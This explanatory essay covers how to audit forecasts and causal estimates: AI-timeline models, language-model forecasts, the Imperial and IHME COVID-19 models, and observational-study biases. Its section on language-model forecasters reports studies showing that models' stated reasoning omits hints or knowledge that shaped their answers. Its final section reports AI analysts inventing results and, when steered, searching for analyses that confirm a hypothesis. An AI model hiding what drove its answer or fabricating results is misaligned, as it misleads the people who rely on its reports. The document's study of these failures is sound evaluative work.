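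The new model was still sensitive to its inputs. METR counted 33 of them and found that changing one, which controls how much harder or easier each doubling gets, could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. It was also unclear whether time horizons measured the right thing. Naam calculated that the original scenario's horizons for 2026 were 111 times as long as those OpenAI found for its own internal work, and 114 times as long as those Google found for its own.

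In August the forecasters gave most weight to a different input, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's simplest version is easy to reproduce. He estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The speedup minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

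Tracing the first input shows how uncertain it is. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4. Starting from 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. If the gain also doubles every 3.5 months, as Kokotajlo calculated from the staff surveys, the date is May 2027.

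Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because this method, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simplified model before he set his inputs.

METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which matches METR's figures (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this speedup less than a 4% chance. They now all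 expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Outsiders cannot fully audit this input. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR's 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, which would put AI's contribution between 1.1 and 2.5. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the specific evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

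Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the model's structural assumption that getting from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts in virtually every field takes only more of the same research. Tadepalli notes that other fields may lack the data this would require, and that METR's findings about AI research are no evidence either way. An auditor who only varied the model's inputs would miss this assumption.

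The corrections in 2025 moved the forecast date more than two years later, and new evidence has since brought it back to 2027. The original code had a bug whatever happens in 2027, but finding it did not show that the date was wrong. Readers of this forecast depended on a physicist with spare time to test it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies routinely test influential forecasts in this way.

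### When the forecaster is a language model

A language model usually gives a probability and a rationale, with no equations to rerun. The recipient can still open each source it cites and check that it exists, supports the claim and is up to date. She should also check whether several articles repeat a single original report, since these count as one piece of evidence.

Next, she can check the base rates. If the rationale includes the claim that three of the last ten similar governments fell within a year, she can ask to see the list and ask why it stops at ten. If only one of the ten before them fell, the base rate across all twenty is 20% instead of 30%.

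She can also check whether the stated reasons lead to the stated number. Suppose the rationale starts from a base rate of 10% and cites two independent warning signs, each of which doubles the odds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. If the forecast is 55%, something missing from the rationale accounts for the difference.

Even a rationale that passes these checks may not describe what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Those models are now old, but in the 2026 study of simulated ignorance, the models' explanations also left out knowledge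 that influenced their forecasts. Ordinary explanations may omit less, because the researchers in that study had told the models to ignore that knowledge.

Rationales can still contain useful evidence, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' tests. But the recipient needs an experiment to find out which facts the forecast depends on.

The simplest way to test whether a forecast depends on the evidence it cites is to alter one of the cited facts. Suppose a system gives a 35% chance of a strike at a port by June, citing a ballot in which 82% of union members supported one. The recipient gives it the same documents with the figure changed to 52% wherever it appears, and turns off web search so that it can't look up the real one. She writes down beforehand that the forecast should fall, then runs each version ten times. If single answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between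 the two averages has a standard error of 4 × √(2/10) = 1.8 points. A fall in the average from 35% to 27% would be clear evidence that the ballot figure affects the forecast, while a fall to 34% could easily be chance.

She should also change a detail that shouldn't affect the forecast, such as the name of the union's spokesman. If the forecast moves just as much, the system is probably reacting to the wording.

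If the forecast doesn't move when she changes the ballot, the system may not have used the ballot. But it may have learned the real result from its training data, or the documents may contain another strong sign of a strike, such as a formal notice to the employer. Changing the ballot and the other sign together can show an effect that changing either alone would not, as with the two inputs in the sales forecast.

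If the forecast falls to 27%, the system is using the ballot, though it may be giving it too much or too little weight. To judge the weight, the recipient needs to know how often strikes have followed votes of about 82% and about 52%.

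## What outside audits of COVID-19 models found

In the spring of 2020, governments had only days to act on models of a new disease. Outsiders later audited two of the most influential models, one from Imperial College London and one from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The epidemic has since run its course, so we can see which faults the auditors caught and whether they caught them in time to affect decisions.

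Imperial's program, CovidSim, simulates tens of millions of people. It uses census and commuting data to give each one an age, a household and a school or workplace, and infected people can infect those they meet. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average (a number called R0), with an average gap of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. They also assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment and 0.9% would die, with much higher rates among the old. They represented a policy by reducing contacts between the simulated people, and the program counted the resulting deaths. To simulate social distancing, for example, they cut contacts at work by 25% and contacts outside home, school and work by 75%.

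The result is a projection, a claim about what would happen under a stated policy. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so it has to account for what people and governments do. This difference matters more for epidemics than for the weather. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* points out that staying home can change the course of an epidemic, but bringing an umbrella doesn't change the chance of a storm.

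### Report 9 and the British lockdown

Imperial College London published Report 9 on 16 March 2020. Its best-known figure is a projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything about the virus, a scenario Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. They projected about 250,000 deaths even if the sick were isolated, their households were quarantined and people over 70 were kept away from others. At the peak, hospitals would still need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as they could provide. Report 9 therefore recommended suppressing the epidemic through distancing by the whole population, possibly for 18 months or more, until a vaccine was available.

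On the same day, the government advised people to isolate and keep their distance, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). It imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The University of Cambridge notes that people have cited Imperial's model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown, but the link was less direct than this suggests. Ferguson states in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that he had no discussions with ministers at any point in the pandemic. His team reported mainly to scientific committees. Rice, Wynne and colleagues add in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) that Report 9 did not specifically model the lockdown that followed.

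### Checking the code

Outsiders couldn't inspect the code when the government acted. Imperial had not released the original version by October 2020, when Rice and colleagues published their paper. Imperial's team worked with Microsoft and the code-sharing site GitHub on a cleaned-up version, which was public by 6 May. That day, in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, Jones (2020) asked a system safety mailing list for expert reviewers and mentioned having little luck finding any for earlier models.

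The programmer John Carmack, who helped with the release, wrote that the program had been a single 15,000-line file that people had worked on for a decade. *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, a discussion on a programmers' forum, quotes his posts. Software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). One critic added that such faults are to be expected from scientists who aren't software specialists.

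Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, tested whether the program produced the published results. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a project in which reviewers independently run the code behind scientific papers. Eglen ran the cleaned-up version, summarised its output with two scripts from Ferguson, and got exactly the same numbers as Ferguson had from that version. Most were within 5% of those in Report 9. Small differences were to be expected because the new version used different population data, assigned people to schools and workplaces differently, and averaged ten runs with different random draws. CODECHECK (2020) issued the certificate on 29 May, 67 days after the lockdown began. CODECHECK (2020) had certified a rival British model on 9 April, also too late to inform the lockdown decision.

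Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so the certificate is no evidence that the assumptions were right. But the untidy code was never a good reason to dismiss the figure of 510,000, because anyone can check that figure roughly without the code. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share z of people who are eventually infected satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z).

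With R0 = 2.4, z is 0.88. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so the expected number of deaths is 65 million × 0.88 × 0.009, or about 515,000. The close match is partly luck, since only 81% of people caught the virus in Imperial's simulation. Still, the calculation shows that the assumptions alone imply hundreds of thousands of deaths, whether or not the code has bugs. Projections for particular policies are harder to check this way, and the quality of the code matters more for them.

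### Re-running the model with other inputs

Rice and colleagues ran the released code with the March 2020 inputs and compared the results with the deaths that followed. They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well if it had used an R0 of 3.0 to 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. Ferguson and colleagues had considered only R0 values from 2.0 to 2.6.

Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in case numbers. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows 49-fold in four weeks, while one that doubles every four days grows 128-fold. Rice and colleagues thought British cases might have doubled about every three days in early March. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, which he said was within the range Report 9 had explored.

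An error in R0 has a proportionally larger effect on Report 9's projections for the recommended policy than on the figure that alarmed the public, the number of deaths if the government took no action. In the report's tables, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths with no action by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. If the government uses all four suppression measures (isolation, quarantine, distancing and school closures) and acts at the earliest trigger, the same change more than doubles deaths over two years, from 5,600 to 12,000.

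The re-run also drew attention to an odd result that was already in Report 9's tables. With an R0 of 2.4, isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the over-70s reduced projected deaths by 49%. When school and university closures were added, the total reduction was only about 30%, so the closures seemed to add about 100,000 deaths. Rice and colleagues explain that in the simulation the closures protect young people from the first wave, so many of them can still catch the virus when the measures end a few months later, which starts a second wave that reaches older people.

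This result depends on the measures ending on schedule without a vaccine. The Science Media Centre quoted an expert who worried that people would take the result out of context and apply it to the wave then spreading through universities. Britain began vaccinating two months later, so delaying infections did more good than in the simulation.

A team led by Peter Coveney of University College London tested many more inputs, and the University of Amsterdam (2020) reported the results in November. CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of which had no effect on COVID-19 simulations. The team tried 60 inputs, with advice from Imperial's modellers, and kept the 19 with the most effect. They varied these together in 6,000 runs on a supercomputer. Three inputs produced between half and two thirds of the variation in deaths: how well social distancing works, how soon the sick begin to isolate, and how long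 it takes an infected person to become infectious.

The team measured how uncertainty grew by dividing the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean. This ratio averaged about 0.2 for the inputs. For projected deaths it was 0.61 in a scenario where the government acted early, and 0.39 in one where it acted later and R0 was higher. The model magnified the uncertainty about threefold in the first scenario and twofold in the second. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths in the first scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, with a small chance of five or six times as many.

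Even these wide ranges didn't cover the actual British deaths well. The team had fixed R0 at 2.4 in one scenario and 2.6 in the other, and the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. An auditor who varies 19 inputs at once can still miss the actual outcome if another important input is fixed at the wrong value.

### Fitting a curve to the deaths

In its first model, IHME assumed that daily deaths in every region would rise and fall along a similar bell-shaped curve, and did not simulate infections. For each region, it estimated the final number of deaths, how quickly deaths grew, and when growth would start to slow. Where a region had little data, IHME relied on data from places further into the epidemic, above all the Chinese province of Hubei, and on the dates of distancing policies.

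Early deaths are a poor guide to the whole curve. Suppose a hypothetical region has 100 deaths today, and daily deaths are growing by 20% a day. If that growth rate falls by one percentage point a day, daily deaths follow a bell curve that peaks in 20 days at about 740, and about 18,500 people die in total. If it falls by two points a day, the curve peaks in 10 days at about 270, and the total is about 4,800. A week ago, the region would have had about 19 daily deaths on the first curve and 15 on the second, a difference that late reporting could easily hide.

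In late March IHME projected 81,114 American deaths over the next four months, with a 95% range of 38,242 to 162,106, as KQED reported. IHME expected deaths to peak on 15 April. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) criticised the model on 31 March, when officials were already citing it at the White House.

On 14 April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) set out the main objections in *Caution Warranted*. The model relied on the assumption that distancing would work equally well everywhere and remain in force. China had imposed stricter measures than other countries, and did so after only 17 deaths, so Hubei's curve was an optimistic guide to New York's. Official counts omitted many deaths or included them late. The forecast ranges were already wide, but they left out several of these sources of error. The projections were also unstable. The one for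 New York rose from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days.

Jewell and colleagues thought the IHME model might be reliable only for short-term projections. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested its next-day predictions of deaths in each state. If the model's 95% intervals were right, actual deaths should have fallen outside them in about 5% of states. The table shows where the actual deaths fell.

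| Date forecast | Version | Inside the interval | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Initial | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | Initial | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | Initial | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | Initial | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | Revised | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 17 April | Revised | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 April | Revised | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | Major revision | 45% | 47% | 8% |

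In 51% to 76% of states, the outcome fell outside the initial model's intervals. IHME revised the model several times in April, and the intervals then contained nearly all the outcomes, but mainly because they had become much wider. The central predictions did not improve. A forecaster who is judged by how often her intervals contain the outcome can always pass by making them wide enough.

In early May IHME added a simulation of how the virus spreads. The intervals became narrower, and death counts in more than half the states again fell outside them, mostly because the model predicted too many deaths. Marchant and colleagues had only a few days of data on this version. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) compares IHME's later forecasts with those of a rival model on six dates from May to September. For forecasts twelve days ahead, IHME's average error was about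 100 deaths per state and the rival's was 64. The rival model's developers made this comparison, so it may favor their model.

*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) tested how well IHME and three other models forecast daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the true number, and no model was clearly better or worse than the others. Jewell and colleagues had advised policymakers to consult several models, but averaging these four would not have helped much if they shared the same errors.

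### How the projections fared

American deaths reached 100,000 in late May, according to Imperial College London's *United States COVID-19 model passes Codecheck*. By then they had already passed IHME's central projection of 81,114 for the whole period, with more than two months left. By the start of August they had passed 150,000, which was nearly double the central projection but still inside the 95% range. The worst end of the range was roughly right, so someone who planned for the central projection would have been badly unprepared.

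For Britain, the fairest comparison is with Report 9's suppression projections. Of those that included all four measures, the most pessimistic was 51,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years. England alone had nearly that many by 1 July 2020. The comparison is imperfect because the actual lockdown differed from the modelled measures, but it supports Rice and colleagues' view that the simulated epidemic began too late and was too slow.

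Nobody can score the projection of 510,000 deaths, because it assumed people would carry on as normal, and many had cut back on travel and meetings even before the lockdown. Britain recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025), but that was with lockdowns and vaccines, so the count neither confirms nor refutes the projection. We can only check the assumptions separately. Replacing the R0 of 2.4 with 3.5 in the textbook formula gives about 565,000 deaths, so correcting the best-documented error slightly raises the no-action figure.

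The Covid inquiry used a model by Ferguson's team to conclude that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the statistics regulator objected to an inquiry summary that said modelling had "established" this. The inquiry accepted that the word was too definite. It had also found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios during the pandemic, a mistake that auditing the code could not have prevented.

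### Whether the findings came in time

| Published in 2020 | Audit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Nautilus on IHME | 15 days before the projected American peak |
| April | Marchant and colleagues on IHME, first version | After the daily deaths they scored, but months before the August total |
| 14 April | Jewell and colleagues on IHME | One day before the projected peak |
| 29 May | CODECHECK on Report 9 | 67 days after the British lockdown |
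| June | *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, the first version of the re-run | After the peak of the first wave |
| June | *A Case Study in Model Failure?* on four models | After the New York deaths it scored |
| November | Coveney's team on CovidSim | About eight months after the lockdown |

Critics published warnings about IHME's summer projection while American officials still had time to plan for more deaths. The critics were right that its assumptions were optimistic and its intervals too narrow. They probably didn't prompt IHME to widen the intervals, because IHME had done so by 4 April, before Jewell and colleagues published.

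None of the listed audits of Report 9 came before the lockdown. The report's most important error was that its modelled epidemic spread too slowly, which Rice and colleagues found only when they could compare the model with months of deaths. CODECHECK could not have caught this error because it did not cover the model's assumptions. But the audits' findings would not have reversed the advice even if they had come earlier. A faster epidemic was a reason to act sooner, and the inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier.

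The lockdown came a week after the report, too soon for a full review of the code. Someone could still have done the textbook calculation in minutes and spent the rest of the week comparing the assumed growth rate with the latest British data. Testing was so limited that the comparison might have been inconclusive, but it would have checked the input that turned out to be wrong.

Waiting for more checks would also have given the epidemic more time to grow. Ferguson told the inquiry that his centre published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February, while the government's modelling committee, which wanted comparable estimates from several groups, did not report one until after 1 March. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold in the 19 days between those dates.

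## Checking a causal estimate made without an experiment

The Covid inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths is a causal estimate because it compares the actual lockdown with a hypothetical earlier one. It came from a simulation, but most causal estimates come from observational studies. Such estimates can be badly wrong even if the data are accurate and the code reproduces the result.

The recipient first needs an exact claim, and "aspirin cuts deaths after colon cancer by 20%" leaves too much open. Epidemiologists fill the gaps with target trial emulation. The researcher writes down the randomized trial she would have run, then follows that protocol as closely as the records allow. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, give an example:

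| Part of the protocol | Aspirin after colon cancer |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Patients one month after their first surgery, with no earlier daily aspirin and no medical reason to avoid it |
| Treatments compared | Start daily aspirin now, or don't |
| Assignment | By chance in the trial; in the records, by what the doctor prescribed, with adjustment for age, heart disease and so on |
| Follow-up | From that day until death or five years |
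| Outcome | Death from any cause |
| Comparison | Five-year risk of death in one group divided by the risk in the other |

This comparison measures the effect of prescribing aspirin, which may differ from the effect of taking it. If most patients stop taking it after a few weeks, prescribing it may not change the number of deaths, even if taking it for five years would.

### Starting the clock at the wrong time

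In a trial, researchers confirm that a patient is eligible, assign a treatment and start counting deaths at the same moment. With old records, the researcher has to choose each of these times afterwards. If she uses later information to assign patients to groups, the treatment can appear to help even when it has no effect.

In *How to estimate the effect of treatment duration on survival outcomes*, Hernán (2018) gives an example of twelve imaginary people for whom aspirin has no effect on survival. Four are due to take no aspirin, four to take it for one year and four to take it for two years. In each group, one person dies in the first year, two die in the second and one survives, so 75% die under every plan. But medical records show only what people took, and someone who dies in the first year can't take aspirin in the second.

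| Aspirin actually taken | People | Deaths within two years | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| First year only | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Both years | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Two years of aspirin now seems to cut deaths by 11%, but everyone in the last row had to survive the first year to be included in it. Epidemiologists call the resulting error immortal time bias.

Hernán's remedy uses only what the researcher knew at the start. Eight people began taking aspirin, and each could then have been following either the one-year or the two-year plan. The researcher therefore makes two copies of each person, one per plan, and drops a copy when the person departs from its plan. Under the two-year plan, the two people who died in the first year still count, because dying is not a departure. Of the six survivors, three continued and three stopped. Each person who continued counts twice,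 to stand in for one who stopped. Two of the three who continued died, so the total is 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 deaths among 8 people, or 75% again.

The bias can be much larger in real studies. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people who had taken statins for over four years had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than people who had taken none. Only people who stayed alive long enough could become long-term users. The study also included people who were already taking statins when follow-up began, so it missed anyone who had already fallen ill while taking them. Other researchers compared people who started statins with people who didn't, counting from the starting date, and found almost identical rates of cancer (a ratio of 1.02).

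*Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that at least 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies had some bias caused by the researchers' design. A reader can often spot this kind of bias by checking whether the definition of a group depends on anything that happened after follow-up began. *Target Trial Emulation Potential and Pitfalls* (Hubbard, 2024) gives the example of a vaccine study that counts people as vaccinated if they received a second dose, but follows them from the first dose.

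Researchers who call their study a "target trial emulation" may not have avoided the problem. Ren, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, examined 237 such studies from leading medical journals. In 15%, the researchers wrongly used later information to decide who was eligible, and in 43% they didn't report every part of the protocol.

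### Whether the groups are comparable

A correct starting time does not remove confounding. The usual first check is for balance, which means that the treated and untreated groups look alike after the researcher has adjusted for their differences. A common rule of thumb is that a gap of more than 0.1 standard deviations is a warning. If the average ages after adjustment are 71 and 68 and the standard deviation is 10 years, the gap is 0.3 standard deviations, so the adjustment has failed for age. But the researcher can check balance only for recorded characteristics.

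She also needs overlap, meaning that similar people received each treatment. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to 500 of 1,000 patients with mild disease and to 990 of 1,000 with severe disease. She has only ten untreated severe patients from whom to estimate what would have happened to all 1,000 without the drug, so each stands in for 100. If one of the ten dies, the estimated death rate is 10%, and if two die, it is 20%.

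Some methods deal with poor overlap by changing which patients the estimate describes. *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics* distinguishes methods that estimate the effect for all patients from overlap weighting, which concentrates on patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. In the hospital example, overlap weighting gives the severe patients only about 4% of the total weight. The result may be a good estimate for patients with mild disease, but a doctor should not rely on it when treating a severely ill patient.

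### Testing the causal diagram

Researchers often justify their adjustments with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A missing arrow can imply that two variables should be unrelated in the data, which anyone with the data can check.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an operation prolongs life. In her diagram, distance from the hospital affects whether people have the operation, the operation affects survival, and age affects both the operation and survival. The diagram has no other arrows. It implies that distance is unrelated to age, and that distance is unrelated to survival among people of the same age who made the same choice about the operation.

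If people who live far away are older, the diagram is wrong. The implication about survival is more useful, because it can expose a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose frail people rarely have the operation and also die sooner. Then patients who travelled a long way for the operation are likely to be unusually fit, so they will live longer than patients who had it close to home.

Passing this test is weaker evidence. The study may be too small to show the pattern, or living far from a hospital may shorten lives and hide the pattern. Different diagrams can also imply the same patterns. If exercise affects weight and weight affects blood pressure, exercise and blood pressure should be unrelated among people of the same weight. The same would be true if both arrows pointed the other way. A diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no such patterns, so the data can't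 contradict it.

### Looking for effects that cannot exist

A researcher can also run her analysis on an outcome that the treatment can't affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control. If vaccinated people have fewer broken bones as well as fewer flu deaths, they were probably more careful or healthier to begin with. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative controls and how to use them* that a good negative control must be unaffected by the treatment and must share the sources of bias that threaten the main result.

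Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the bias should be shared. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* used several negative controls, including ingrown toenails and accidental injuries. It also compared people who got a flu vaccine on odd-numbered dates with those who got one on even-numbered dates. Whether the date is odd or even is close to random, so this comparison would almost certainly find no difference even if the main results were badly confounded. It might catch a programming error, but its diagnostic ratio for detecting confounding is about 1.

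Even a well-chosen control can show no effect because it is too rare to measure precisely, or because two biases cancel out. With dozens of controls, a researcher can instead estimate how large the errors of her method usually are. Suppose she finds a risk ratio of 1.5, meaning that the outcome is 1.5 times as common in the treated group. Its logarithm is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.1, so it looks highly significant at about four standard errors from zero. But the logarithms for her negative controls, which should be zero, average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 beyond what chance explains. The corrected result is

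(0.41 − 0.2) / √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.9

standard errors from zero, which is no evidence of an effect. This correction assumes that the errors for the controls are typical of the error in the main result, and it makes real effects easier to miss.

A placebo test checks for an effect at a time when the policy couldn't have had one. Suppose some cities adopt a policy in 2022, and their deaths fall from 100 per 100,000 people to 90 by 2024, while other cities stay at 100. The researcher pretends that the policy began in 2020 and repeats the analysis on data from 2020 to 2022. If deaths in the adopting cities fell from 110 to 100 over those years while the other cities stayed flat, she finds the same "effect" before the policy existed. If they didn't fall, she has ruled out an earlier trend, but a new hospital that opened in the month the policy began could still explain the later drop.

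The same idea works for vaccines. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, compared estimates of flu vaccine effectiveness during and outside the flu season. If a flu vaccine seems to save lives when there is no flu, the people who choose it were already healthier. For COVID-19, *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* suggests looking at infections in the ten days after vaccination, before the vaccine can work. A difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated in those days doesn't necessarily mean that results months later are biased, because people who feel ill may postpone their appointment, which would make the vaccinated look healthier for a few days.

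### Comparing designs with different weaknesses

Two studies that agree provide more evidence if the same flaw is unlikely to affect both. Suppose people who take a heart drug have 0.7 times the heart attack rate of people who don't. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because health-conscious people are more likely to take the drug. A second study compares the same people before and after they start the drug, and finds a ratio of 0.9. This probably understates the benefit, because people's risk rises as they age. If both judgements about the direction of bias are right, the true ratio is between 0.7 and 0.9. If both studies had compared users with non-users and found 0.7, their agreement would have provided little evidence about whether health-consciousness explained the results.

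### Why the data can't rule out confounding

Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 100 of them die, while 200 die among 1,000 who don't take it. There are at least two explanations:

- The groups were alike at the start, and the drug prevented 100 deaths.
- The drug does nothing. Among the 2,000 patients, 300 had a fatal condition that nobody recorded, and 100 of these happened to be in the group that took the drug.

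Both explanations produce exactly the same records, so no test that uses only those records can tell them apart. Recording more characteristics doesn't solve the problem, because patients who are alike in all of them could still differ in a hidden condition. Negative controls don't solve it either, since the condition might kill people without affecting anything else in the data.

In a randomized trial, researchers can dismiss the second explanation because they know the drug was assigned at random. Chance would almost never split 300 dying patients so unevenly. An observational study needs a similar argument from outside the data, such as knowledge of how doctors decided whom to treat.

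### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Since nobody can rule out a hidden factor, researchers calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose the factor is a times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by b. The largest risk ratio it can create without any real effect is ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a equal to b and solving for the strength that produces the observed risk ratio RR gives

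E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) define the E-value as the minimum strength of association, measured as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed association. For an observed risk ratio (RR) above 1, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), so a risk ratio of 2 gives 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A confounder with a weaker link to the treatment needs a stronger link to the outcome. In this example, if its risk ratio with the treatment is 2.5, its risk ratio with the outcome must be at least 6. For a protective effect, where RR is below 1, the researcher uses 1/RR in the formula.

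The E-value for a risk ratio of 2 can make the result look too robust, because the estimate is uncertain. If the 95% confidence interval starts at 1.2, a hidden factor of strength 1.7 could be enough to bring its lower end down to 1. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends reporting the interval's E-value too (here 1.7), naming the likely hidden factors, and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured factors.

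The main criticism of the E-value is that it contains no new information. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* points out that it is just a transformation of the risk ratio, and that there is no general rule for how small is too small. A value of 3.4 might be convincing where known risk factors rarely double the risk, but not in a study of lung cancer that lacks data on smoking. The formula also doesn't account for how common the unmeasured factor is. To explain away a risk ratio of 2 with both links at 3.4, every treated person must have the factor. If only 30% of them do, removing its influence leaves a risk ratio of 1.4.

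An absurd estimate also produces a large E-value. *European Epidemiological Patterns of Cannabis- and Substance-Related Body Wall Congenital Anomalies* lists an E-value of 7.5 × 10⁹⁵, which implies a risk ratio about half that size. A ratio that large is far more likely to come from a problem with the model than from cannabis. The mistaken statin result has an E-value of about 8, but its problem was the timing, which the E-value doesn't address.

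Researchers who report E-values rarely conclude that confounding probably threatens any of their main findings. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported E-values, and only 14 of them reached that conclusion.

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed an alternative for linear regression, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents alongside the E-value. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden factor would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. "Remaining" means after adjustment for everything measured. Let t be the estimate divided by its standard error, let n be roughly the number of people minus the number of variables in the regression, and let f = t/√n. Then

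robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

With t = 4 and n = 1,000, f is 0.126 and the robustness value is 12%, which is also just a transformation of the result. The method is more useful for comparing a hidden factor with measured variables. Suppose age explains 2% of the remaining variation in who gets treated and 3% of the remaining variation in the outcome. A hidden factor as strong as age would shrink the estimate by about a fifth, and one three times as strong would shrink it by about 60%. The recipient can then ask a doctor whether anything missing from the data could matter three times as much as age, which is easier to answer than whether 12% is a lot. The answer is still a judgement about a factor that nobody measured.

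### One dataset, many analysts

Competent researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data. In a study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine didn't. The teams had made different but reasonable choices about which players to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

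*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI, using four models from 2025 to run 4,946 analyses of the red card data and two other datasets. Each run started with the same data, the same hypothesis and an exact definition of the effect to estimate, and the model made all the other choices. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. The results of the remaining 3,303 still varied widely, and on a question about television news and political views, they differed even in the direction of the effect.

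The researchers also varied the instructions. Telling the AI that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling it to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis had a large effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging instructions than with the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most encouraging instructions, compared with 23% of those with neutral ones, which narrowed the gap without closing it. The 66-point difference came from a randomized trial's data, so an analyst looking for a particular answer can bias the conclusion even when the data come from an experiment.

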